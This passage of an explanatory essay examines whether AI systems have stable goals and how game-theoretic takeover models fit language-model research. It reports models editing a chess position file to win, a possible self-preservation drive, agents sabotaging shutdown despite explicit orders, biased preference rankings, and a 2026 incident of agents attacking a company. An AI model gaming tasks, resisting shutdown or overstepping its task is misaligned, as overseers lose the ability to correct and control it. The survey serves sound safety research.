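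In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that an AI could pursue a strategy over years. They argue that it would be competing against people who have AI systems too. These would be what they call short-term systems, which produce work that can be judged on its own merits, such as a program or the design of a bridge. The contest would then be like one between a company run by a human with AI engineers and a company run entirely by AI.

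They expect the AI chief executive to have little advantage, because large social systems are chaotic. Weather forecasts need more data and skill the further ahead they look, and beyond some point nobody can do better than a simple rule of thumb. If business and politics are similar, more intelligence soon stops improving a long-range plan.

The evidence cited is test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored 1.2 above average and earned a third as much. This shows that companies do not choose leaders by test scores alone. It is weak evidence that intelligence hardly matters for leadership, because scores in the same table rise with company size, and the heads of the smallest companies scored only about 0.4 above average.

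The argument from chaos works best against plans that must be fixed in advance. A strategy in game theory, however, lets a player react to events it could not foresee, just as a sailor can reach the harbour without predicting every gust. Chaos still limits what anyone can achieve by setting up an advantage years ahead, and in that respect Barak and Edelman are probably right that the returns to skill diminish.

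Yudkowsky uses his story to answer the idea that people with AI tools would keep up. After losing, the small-town player proposes teaming up with the master, since each must have strengths the other lacks. The master answers that this is true of life but not of chess, where one player can simply be better than another. If long-range planning is like chess, a human chief executive adds nothing to a team of AI engineers, but she may add a lot if it depends on many kinds of local knowledge. Barak and Edelman's argument also depends on the short-term systems continuing to work for their users, which they consider true by design.

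Board games cannot settle this disagreement, because ratings and handicap matches measure neither of the two quantities that skill affects in the conflict models, the cost of a takeover and its chance of success.

### Language models in small payoff games

Experiments with language models usually involve much simpler games, in which a small table lists every payoff. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had several models play repeated rounds of such games against one another, simple programmed strategies and people. The prompt described the payoffs in words, and each model answered with its choice.

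GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated with a cooperative partner, but after a single defection by its partner it defected for the rest of the game. It became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes. Its early cooperation departed from the theory, because a known last round rules out cooperation by the same backward reasoning that would end trade in Salib and Goldstein's model. Even so, cooperating raised its score when the partner cooperated too.

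GPT-4 did worse in the battle of the sexes, where both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. Taking turns is an obvious fair solution, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite even when its partner alternated. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, it recognised the pattern. Telling it to make this prediction before each choice led it to alternate as well. The payoffs were the same with and without this instruction, so nobody could have predicted the change from them alone.

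The story around the payoffs can also affect a model's choices. Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari (2024) presented the same kinds of games as dealings between friends, businesses or countries, among other settings. GPT-3.5's choices depended heavily on the setting, while GPT-4's followed the payoffs more closely. Under standard game theory, only the payoffs should affect a player's choices. A modeller could reply that the story changes what the player cares about, but then the stated payoffs no longer represent the player's preferences.

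Models from different developers also play differently. In 2025, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, varying the chance that each match would end after the current round. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against hostile ones, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when they lost many points by doing so. A prediction about whether an AI system will cooperate or defect may therefore hold for one company's system but not another's in the same game.

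All of these models are old, and the prisoner's dilemma appears many times in their training text. A newer model that plays the equilibrium may be reproducing a textbook answer. The stakes were also just numbers in a prompt, so the results are better evidence about how wording affects a choice than about what an agent would do if it had something to gain.

### When the board is a file

In the payoff games, a model could only pick one of the listed choices. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, removed that restriction in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025). It gave language models access to a computer running a chess game and told them to beat a much stronger engine. The models could enter moves and run other commands, and the computer stored the position in a file.

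Some models changed the stored position to one where they were winning instead of playing on. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with the game in more than a third of its attempts, and DeepSeek's R1 in roughly one in ten, without any suggestion that they should. They succeeded much less often than they tried. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lacked the same training in extended reasoning, tried it only after the researchers told them that ordinary play would not work.

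These rates are for particular AI models and a particular prompt, which told them to win and did not forbid touching the files. A person given the same task might have asked whether that was allowed. The result is therefore poor evidence of hostility towards the people who set the task, but much better evidence of what a formal model leaves out.

In a game graph for chess, every arrow is a legal move, and from a bad enough position against a perfect opponent, no path leads to a win. The computer in the experiment made another arrow available, from almost any position directly to one that the software would score as won. As in the escape game, a single added arrow changes who can win, so a correct proof about the chess graph would not have helped predict the outcome.

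The modeller can add "edit the file" to the list of moves, but then has to think of replacing the opposing engine, changing the program that declares the winner, and whatever else the computer permits. It is usually easier to restrict the system until it fits the model. KataGo cannot move its opponent's stones, however strong it becomes, because the game software accepts only legal moves from it. Engineers can restrict an agent with a command line in a similar way by keeping the position and the referee program on a machine the agent cannot write to. Whether the list of moves is complete then depends on the agent's access permissions, which engineers can test before they rely on the proof.

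## Whether a learned system has a goal, and how this is measured

A modeller has to propose a payoff or winning condition that predicts what a learned system will do, because an engineer can't look up the system's goal the way they can look up which files an agent may write to. Whether the system has such a goal depends partly on how "having a goal" is defined and partly on what experiments show.

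### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

Much of the research on this question starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it has goals and knowledge. For example, it is far easier to predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules than by studying its circuits or code. In Dennett's view, a system has goals to the extent that this approach helps to predict its behaviour. Having a goal is therefore a matter of degree, and it does not show whether the system is conscious.

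Suppose somebody moves the old files on the server to a new folder. A fixed script would keep searching the original folder. The clean-up agent might instead look for the files and find them. We could predict this by assuming that it is trying to clear them, but not from a list of its past actions.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) applies the intentional stance to AI and treats a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts robustly to achieve coherent goals in a range of environments. A Go program adapts well, but only within Go. Language models are far more general, but irrelevant features of a prompt can change what they do. Other philosophers want evidence from inside the system, such as an internal representation of what it is said to believe.

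### Does capability force a system to have a payoff?

Omohundro expects capable systems to choose as if they had a payoff, and relies on the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The theorem concerns an agent that chooses between gambles and whose preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
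- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it prefers a gamble on A or C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

An agent that meets all four axioms chooses as if it were maximising the average of some payoff. The usual argument that capable agents will meet the axioms, which extends Omohundro's point about the circling traveller, is that breaking them wastes resources, so training, competition or the agent itself should remove the flaw.

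Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that the conclusion is empty, because every possible behaviour maximises some payoff. A robot that twitches forever maximises a payoff that is 1 for exactly that sequence of twitches and 0 for anything else. It satisfies the axioms, yet gains nothing from money or power. To predict that an agent will gather resources, one has to assume that its payoff depends on something simpler in the world, such as games won, and this does not follow from the axioms.

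Katja Grace replied in 2021 that the arguments still describe a pressure towards consistent preferences. If a system already cares about outcomes in the world and its preferences conflict, it does worse by its own standards, so it has a reason to make them consistent. This is a good answer for systems that already resemble goal-pursuing agents, but it doesn't give the twitching robot a reason to become one.

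Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent can violate the completeness axiom without giving up anything it could have kept. Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, but is not indifferent either, because adding a free breakfast to the Rome trip would not make it prefer Rome. It might trade Rome with breakfast for Oslo, then Oslo for Rome without breakfast, and end up worse off. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. It then refuses the second trade, and its preferences remain incomplete.

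John Wentworth and David Lorell answered that an agent with incomplete preferences could often do better on average by committing in advance to a way of settling the cases where it has no preference, after which it would behave as if its preferences were complete. But the agent would make this commitment only if it noticed the gain and could bind itself, and training may never give it the occasion. The dispute matters for the proposal that an AI should have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, since an agent that completed its preferences might come to prefer one of them.

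### Why the reward need not become the goal

In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner, a co-author of the power-seeking theorems, argued against treating the reward function that developers choose in reinforcement learning as the trained system's payoff in a game. During training, the reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the system, strengthening whatever tendencies came before a high number. If developers reward a clean-up agent for each finished job, training may strengthen a habit of opening the oldest folder first, or of writing short lists that operators approve quickly, and neither habit is a desire for reward.

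Ward makes the same point more briefly. The argument shows that reward does not automatically become the system's goal, but it still could. A system that recognised what raises its reward and acted on it might score well in training, and training would then strengthen that tendency. Turner's point also limits what the power-seeking theorems can predict, because they describe strategies that maximise reward, which a trained system may not follow.

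In 2022, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues clearly demonstrated goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but the goal its developers intended does not. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later placed the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the right-hand end and often ignored the coin.

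The reward was correct and depended on the coin throughout. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" predicted the same behaviour, so a modeller could not have told from the agent's behaviour there which payoff to write down. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer, but developers can use this remedy only if they have thought of the ambiguity.

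### Formal tests for agents

Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a statistical test in *Agents and Devices* (2018). An observer compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device follows an input-output rule, while an agent pursues some payoff but occasionally acts at random. The observer gives simpler explanations a higher starting probability, then updates the probabilities based on what the system does.

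Suppose food appears on the left or right at random, and an animal goes to the correct side ten times out of ten. An agent that wants food and makes the right choice 95% of the time would produce this record with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A device that moves at random would produce it with probability 1/1,024. If the two explanations were equally likely at the start, the agent is now about 600 times more likely than the random device. But a device with the rule "turn towards the smell" would produce the same record every time. The observer's conclusion then depends on whether they consider the agent or this device the simpler explanation, and in a setting this small it could well be the device.

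*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) treats a system as an agent if it would adapt when its actions had different effects. If a heater were rewired so that switching it on cooled the room, a person who wanted to be warm would switch it off, but an ordinary thermostat would keep switching it on when the room got cold. Whether a learned system adapts can depend on when the change happens. A program would learn to use the new wiring if it were trained with it, but might fail if the wiring changed after training.

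Kenton and colleagues' test determines only whether something is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, of how much better than chance a proposed payoff predicts a system's choices. It uses a range of predictions, from a system that hardly pursues the payoff to one that pursues it perfectly. Each prediction is the most random behaviour that achieves a given level of success, so it requires no assumptions about the system beyond the payoff. The score comes from the prediction that fits best.

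For one choice between two actions, only one of which serves the goal, the calculation is short. If the system picks that action with probability p, the best prediction also uses p, and the score is

p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2

The first two terms add up to the average logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what happened. The last term subtracts the result for a coin flip, −ln 2. The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms.

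| How often the system picks the action that serves the goal | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

The score for 60% is low because a coin flip predicts such a system almost as well as the goal does. Scores add up over many decisions, so twenty separate choices at 60% total about 0.40, slightly more than one choice at 90%. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the system is pursuing the goal and not acting at random. They also point out that a system that picks the right action only 10% of the time also scores 0.37, because random choices would rarely avoid the goal so reliably.

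### A score for one proposed goal

The same behaviour can score highly for one goal and zero for another. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse whose cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, it scores 0.37 for the goal of getting cheese. It scores 0 for the goal of going left, because it goes left exactly half the time. An observer who did not consider cheese as a possible goal might conclude that the mouse had no goal.

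The opposite mistake can occur when the proposed payoff may depend on the system's own actions. Any system that never varies its response then gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Shah's twitching robot is an example. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring goals that concern other things, such as where the mouse ends up, and warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little.

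They tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. As they made the agent act more randomly, its score fell towards zero. The score also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still played perfectly, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it. When the algorithm could search for the payoff that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so acted as if only those squares were its goal.

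These scores describe behaviour only in the situations tested. In the original CoinRun levels, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end would have scored equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those in Kenton and colleagues' test might separate true goals from spurious ones. Their own measure requires running different strategies in the environment, and they expect it to be hard to compute for large systems.

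*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a definition that is easier to compute, based on whether a strategy is nearly optimal for many reward functions that reward only a few states. No single score has become standard, and experiments on language models mostly use their own measures.

### Do models rank outcomes consistently?

The most direct evidence that language models have something like a payoff comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It had 23 models choose which they preferred in pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. To allow for inconsistent answers, it gave each outcome a payoff that varies randomly around an average. If two outcomes have averages one unit apart and each varies with a standard deviation of 1, a model should choose the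 one with the higher average in about 76% of comparisons.

This description fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The payoffs that larger models assigned to gambles were also closer to the average payoff of the possible results, as the expected utility theorem requires. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this if asked directly.

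Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that a good fit to a fixed list of outcomes was enough. They took statements from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, forming a ladder from least to most desirable. If a model prefers a statement to some alternative, improving the statement should not make the model less likely to choose it. They compared 100 ladders with 30 other statements and counted how often the model's preference for the ladder statement never fell as the statement became more desirable.

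GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not consistently increase with model size. The test is strict, since a fall from 50% to 48% at a single step counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues also measure the overall trend. Even so, a modeller who inferred a payoff from the original statements would often make the wrong prediction about a slightly better version of one of them.

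### One ranking or several

A model's inconsistent choices could be noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this using a property that the choices must have if the noise affects each option independently and in the same way, whatever its distribution. If the model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates.

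In nearly every task, seven open-weight models broke this rule more often than noise could explain. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit. It tended to choose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and order of the question fixed.

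A system that switches between several consistent rankings would show this pattern. Suppose it uses one of three rankings at random: A, B, C; or B, C, A; or C, A, B. It then prefers A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and C to A two times in three. Voting theorists have long known that majority preferences can form a cycle like this even when every voter is consistent. Chawla and colleagues fitted a model with several rankings to the choices, and it often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

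The number of rankings needed varied widely between models and tasks. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the car dilemmas but about three for judging jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five for the dilemmas. In tests on artificial data, the method was less reliable with five rankings than with up to four, so the highest figures are uncertain. Several rankings were also needed for some models' answers about which of two American cities was larger. That question has a correct answer, so at least some of these rankings must reflect patterns of error rather than competing values.

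These results conflict less with Mazeika and colleagues' than they appear to, because one ranking can predict which option wins in most pairs and still be systematically wrong about the rest. The models in the newer study were also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters.

The helper in an assistance game has a related problem because it must estimate a person's payoff. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments of a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much that person would pay. No single payoff function could reproduce the answers closely. An assistant built on such judgments could have the goal of serving its user but rely on inconsistent estimates of her preferences.

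### Do stated preferences govern behaviour?

A payoff is useful in a game only if it predicts the player's moves. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest measured payoff more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance when there are many options, but the models were only stating what they would choose in an imaginary situation.

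Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first measured the preferences of seven models and found that a single ranking predicted 94.4% of choices it had not been fitted to. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, promising that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. The promised outcome was sometimes one the model ranked highly and sometimes one it ranked near the bottom. Judges compared the resulting work without knowing which kind of outcome the model had been promised.

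The judges, who were also language models, preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling models how important it was to do well produced a win rate of 76.8%, so the models could do better work and the judges could notice it. Models also did worse work when success would fund something harmful, winning 40.5% of the time against a version with no sponsor.

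The models may not have believed in the sponsor. They wrote worse for harmful causes, which shows that they did not simply ignore the promised consequences, but developers train models to avoid obvious harms, and this training could lower quality without the models weighing outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also tested only the quality of writing, and preferences might matter more when a model chooses what to do than when it decides how well to do it. Still, a modeller who used these rankings as payoffs would predict extra effort that did not appear. GPT-4o's apparent exchange rate between American and Japanese lives is therefore poor evidence that it would act to make such a trade.

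### Do models pursue the goals they are given?

A user's instruction is a more natural candidate for a goal than a preference about pet parrots. Success alone is a poor measure of how hard a model pursues it, because a model may fail for lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's result with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

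goal-directedness = (actual result − random result)/(result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. For a block 9 cm tall, a single measurement is typically off by about 0.9 cm, while the average of nine is off by about 0.3 cm. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and used its errors to work out how tall a tower it should be able to build. In a made-up example, if random towers average 15 cm and a model that should be able to build a 17 cm tower builds one of 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75.

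Most models scored below 1, and all of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Prompting models to try hard helped somewhat, but they still did not use their abilities fully.

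The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score measures a stable property of each model. It does not show what other goals the models might have. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which works against careful measurement. A model with two goals can look like one that pursues a single goal weakly. The models tested are also old now, and Everitt and colleagues could not systematically test models trained to reason at length.

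*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS 20B as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. The model did worse on larger grids with more walls, as expected of a player with limited skill. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first and reached the goal.

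The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves went towards the key. The description "reach the goal square" therefore predicted the agent's behaviour very well, but not the direction of its errors. An opponent who knew about the key could use it as a lure, much as the ring attacker lured KataGo.

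Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity, from which they could decode a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's actions mostly agreed with this map. Philosophers who find the intentional stance too permissive ask for this kind of evidence, although here it comes from one fairly small model with a complete view of a simple grid.

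### Are failures consistent?

If a capable system pursues the wrong goal, its failures should have something in common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether they do by asking models the same questions many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias, while one that gives a different wrong answer each time has mostly variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

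| Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The measure needs careful reading because a fall in bias can raise incoherence. The model in the last row has no more variance than the model in the first row and makes far fewer errors, but it is five times as incoherent because its bias is lower.

The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models in several sizes. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, answered questions about AI safety, and fixed bugs in real software, usually with at least 30 attempts at each task. On all of these tasks, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question, because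 harder questions take longer and this might explain the pattern. The long attempts were much more incoherent but about as accurate.

More reasoning does not necessarily make a model erratic. When Hägele and colleagues allowed models to reason more, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Ajayi and colleagues also found that preferences were more consistent when reasoning was switched on. An unusually long attempt may be one that has gone wrong. Averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to their number, but averaging is not possible when an agent's first attempt has an irreversible effect, such as deleting a file.

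The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose, though those results were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of several sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so their knowledge of the target improved faster than their reliability in reaching it.

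From this, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The evidence for the first prediction is better than for the second. A model with an unusual goal has no reason to answer a science question wrongly, so errors on science questions reveal little about such goals. Hägele and colleagues believe that the rewards for their tasks were well specified, and worry that bias would dominate where rewards were not. The coin agent made consistent errors of this kind even though its reward was correct.

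Variance can also come from pursuing a goal. In the escape game with a hidden move, the AI's best strategy was to pick the round for its escape at random, because a predictable AI would be caught. Across many runs, its behaviour would look erratic although its goal never changed. Such deliberate randomness cannot explain scattered answers to science questions, where the AI gains nothing by being unpredictable. In a contest with an overseer, however, a high variance share would not show that the AI had no goal.

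### When one player with one goal is a reasonable model

The best support for the single-player model comes from short tasks with an explicit goal. The grid agent fetched its key, reached its square and ignored irrelevant changes to the layout, and the strongest models in the block tasks used nearly all their measured ability. For an agent like the file-clearing one, "finish the job as instructed" is a sensible first guess at the payoff, as long as the modeller also tests situations where the instruction and a simpler habit would lead to different actions.

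The evidence is much weaker for a single broad payoff that a model carries from one task to the next. A ranking can summarise most of a model's forced choices, but it often fails when the options change slightly, and it did not predict effort in Zhou and Ackerman's tasks. The conflict models depend on this kind of payoff, because an AI that takes over to protect its future must care about the same thing before and after the takeover. None of these studies rules out that more capable systems, or systems trained on longer tasks, will have such a payoff.

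Game theory can model imperfect players, for example by letting the AI make mistakes that become rarer the more it would lose by them, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do for the human in the off-switch game. In Saklakov's model with a discount factor of 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 0.01, a takeover is worth 39 after a deduction of 60, while staying is worth 50.25, so a perfect player never attempts a takeover. A player that makes mistakes with β = 5 attempts one about 10% of the time. For these payoffs, that rate depends entirely on β, which can't be estimated from Hägele and colleagues' results because they did not vary how much the model would lose from a mistake.

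If a model switches between rankings, the modeller can instead add a chance move that selects the AI's payoff at the start of each run. This changes how much testers can learn from a test. Suppose the clean-up agent acts as a helper in 99% of runs and as a rival in the rest, and cannot tell when it is being tested. There is then an 82% chance that testers would see only the helper in twenty runs, whereas an agent that was always a rival would delete files without asking in the first run.

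It also weakens Salib and Goldstein's case for treating many copies of a system as one player. Among a thousand copies of this clean-up agent, about ten would act as rivals at any one time, and the rest would have no reason to join them.

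## Language-model agents under shutdown orders and in the incidents of 2026

Researchers can test the game models fairly directly by giving an agent a task, ordering it to stop halfway, and recording what it does. In July 2026, hundreds of agents left the task their developers had set them and attacked another company. No experimenter had planned this incident, but it also provides evidence about the models.

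### Predictions about an order to stop

Omohundro's fixed-goal agent resists shutdown whenever being switched off would keep it from its goal and resistance is likely enough to work. In the off-switch game, the helper defers to the human if it has real doubts about its action and thinks the human can judge that action well.

A harmless task, such as a set of sums, may not distinguish these two agents. A helper has little reason to think that finishing the sums could hurt anyone, so, like the nearly certain robot in the off-switch game, it defers only to a very reliable human. An overconfident helper and an agent that cares only about sums might therefore both ignore the shutdown order.

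Other explanations are easier to tell apart with a small payoff model, constructed here for illustration. Let T be what the agent gains by finishing its task, S what it gains from staying on for its own sake, and W the weight it gives to an order to allow shutdown. If interference always works and costs nothing, the agent interferes when

T + S > W

Omohundro's chess robot has a large T and no S or W. An agent with a survival drive has a positive S even when it has nothing left to do. Several experiments change one of these terms and keep the others roughly constant.

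### Sums and a shutdown notice

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports an experiment by Palisade Research, the group behind the chess tests. The researchers gave language models a series of simple maths problems and, partway through, a notice that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. When the researchers then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down, three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never interfered, with or without the instruction.

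The same three researchers later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes interfered with shutdown, and that some models did so at rates of up to 97% despite an explicit instruction not to. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* attributes the highest rate to Grok 4, while Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* gives 23% for o3. Because the rates differ so much, measurements of one system are a poor guide to how another will behave.

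Stricter wording of the shutdown instruction mostly reduced interference, but Grok 4's interference rate rose from 93% to 97%. Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. OpenAI trains its models to do the opposite and prioritize developers' instructions over users'. Schlatter and colleagues could not explain why models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt.

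### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

Some readers of the first results objected that the models had received conflicting instructions, since a model that allows the shutdown cannot finish the problems. Schlatter and colleagues responded with four clearer prompts, the strictest of which ranked the shutdown instruction above every other. The models interfered less often but did not stop. Codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests when told to allow it even if the task was unfinished.

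A team at Google's AI laboratory pursued the objection further. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition. The middle column relates each change to the payoff model above:

| What the team changed | Effect in the payoff model | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | Starting point | 7% |
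| Told the model to comply with any shutdown message | Raises W | 84% |
| Ranked that instruction above all others | Raises W further | 100% |
| Also warned that a newer model would replace this one | Raises S | 100% |
| Moved the shutdown to after the task, with the less clear instructions | Removes T | 100% |

The team counted any response except immediately requesting the next problem as a failure, including attempts to submit the answers early. Gemini's 7% in the first row therefore leaves 93% of runs that were failures but not necessarily all sabotage. Schlatter and colleagues, by contrast, counted only successful sabotage.

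The last row is the best evidence against a strong survival drive. Gemini always complied once the task was finished and it had no work left to protect. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did the same in 500 runs each. This shows that S was smaller than W, but not that S was zero, and the team accepts that a mild preference for self-preservation is possible.

Another possible complication is that in 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning included the idea that the shutdown message might be part of the real puzzle. The team compares this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking a key will end the game early may assume the announcement is a trick.

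Google DeepMind also tried the clarified prompts that Palisade had published and found them less effective than its own. A small independent replication for BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, had a similar result. In that replication, o4-mini interfered in about 15% of 100 runs under Palisade's original setup, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With prompts based on Google DeepMind's, it never interfered. Zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

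### What the two readings imply for a fixed goal

Gemini's compliance with the shutdown order rose from 7% to 100% when the wording changed. This rules out, at least in this setting, a model in which Gemini's only goal was to finish the sums, because such an agent would have given the order no weight however it was worded. Google DeepMind's interpretation is that Gemini's goal was to do what the user asked, but it had trouble working out what that was. If so, a modeller can't specify Gemini's payoff without knowing the prompt.

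Schlatter and colleagues mostly did not consider a survival drive a good explanation, one of them wrote in a discussion of the 2025 results. In a later fundraising post, *Help keep AI under human control*, their group, Palisade Research, concludes that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore harder to interrupt. That would mean training has made T large enough in some models to outweigh a clear order. This explanation fits Grok 4's results better than ambiguity in the instructions does. But neither explains why a stricter order increased the model's interference, or why developers' instructions carried less weight than users'.

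The effect of threatening the model is also consistent with a small S. When Schlatter and colleagues warned the models that they would "never run again", interference rose substantially in every model they tested. A similar threat made no difference in Google DeepMind's test, where the order had clear priority. A modest increase in S could change the model's choice when W is only slightly larger than T, but have no effect when W is much larger. However, Schlatter and colleagues think the models probably recognised the threat as fictional, in which case they may have been playing a part.

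A reader of the 2025 post proposed that these models behave as if a hidden grader would mark their work, because much of their training took that form. The reader rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule under which, after a shutdown warning, only the shutdown itself earned points. Three OpenAI models then avoided shutdown in at most 1% of 100 runs. When told that they would never run again, one model avoided it in 2% of runs and the others in none. The reader had refined the prompt by trial and error on two of the models, so the results are probably better than an untested prompt would have produced. Still, the goal of getting a good mark predicts more of the behaviour than the goal of finishing the sums or the goal of staying on.

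The remaining disagreement is about what these results mean for more capable systems. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's post, one reader argued that an AI without a lasting desire to survive would still resist shutdown if it worked out, each time it received a goal, that being off would prevent it from reaching that goal. It would resist as consistently as an agent with a survival drive, even if its goal changed with every conversation. A member of the team replied that developers who can set the goal for each conversation can also add a rule that shutdown always comes first.

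That reply holds only as long as written rules continue to influence how models behave. The reader expects training on longer tasks to strengthen the reasoning that leads to resistance, and doubts that developers can write an exception for every harmful shortcut. The arithmetic experiments cannot settle this, because the models stood to lose only a few minutes of work.

### When there is no task to protect

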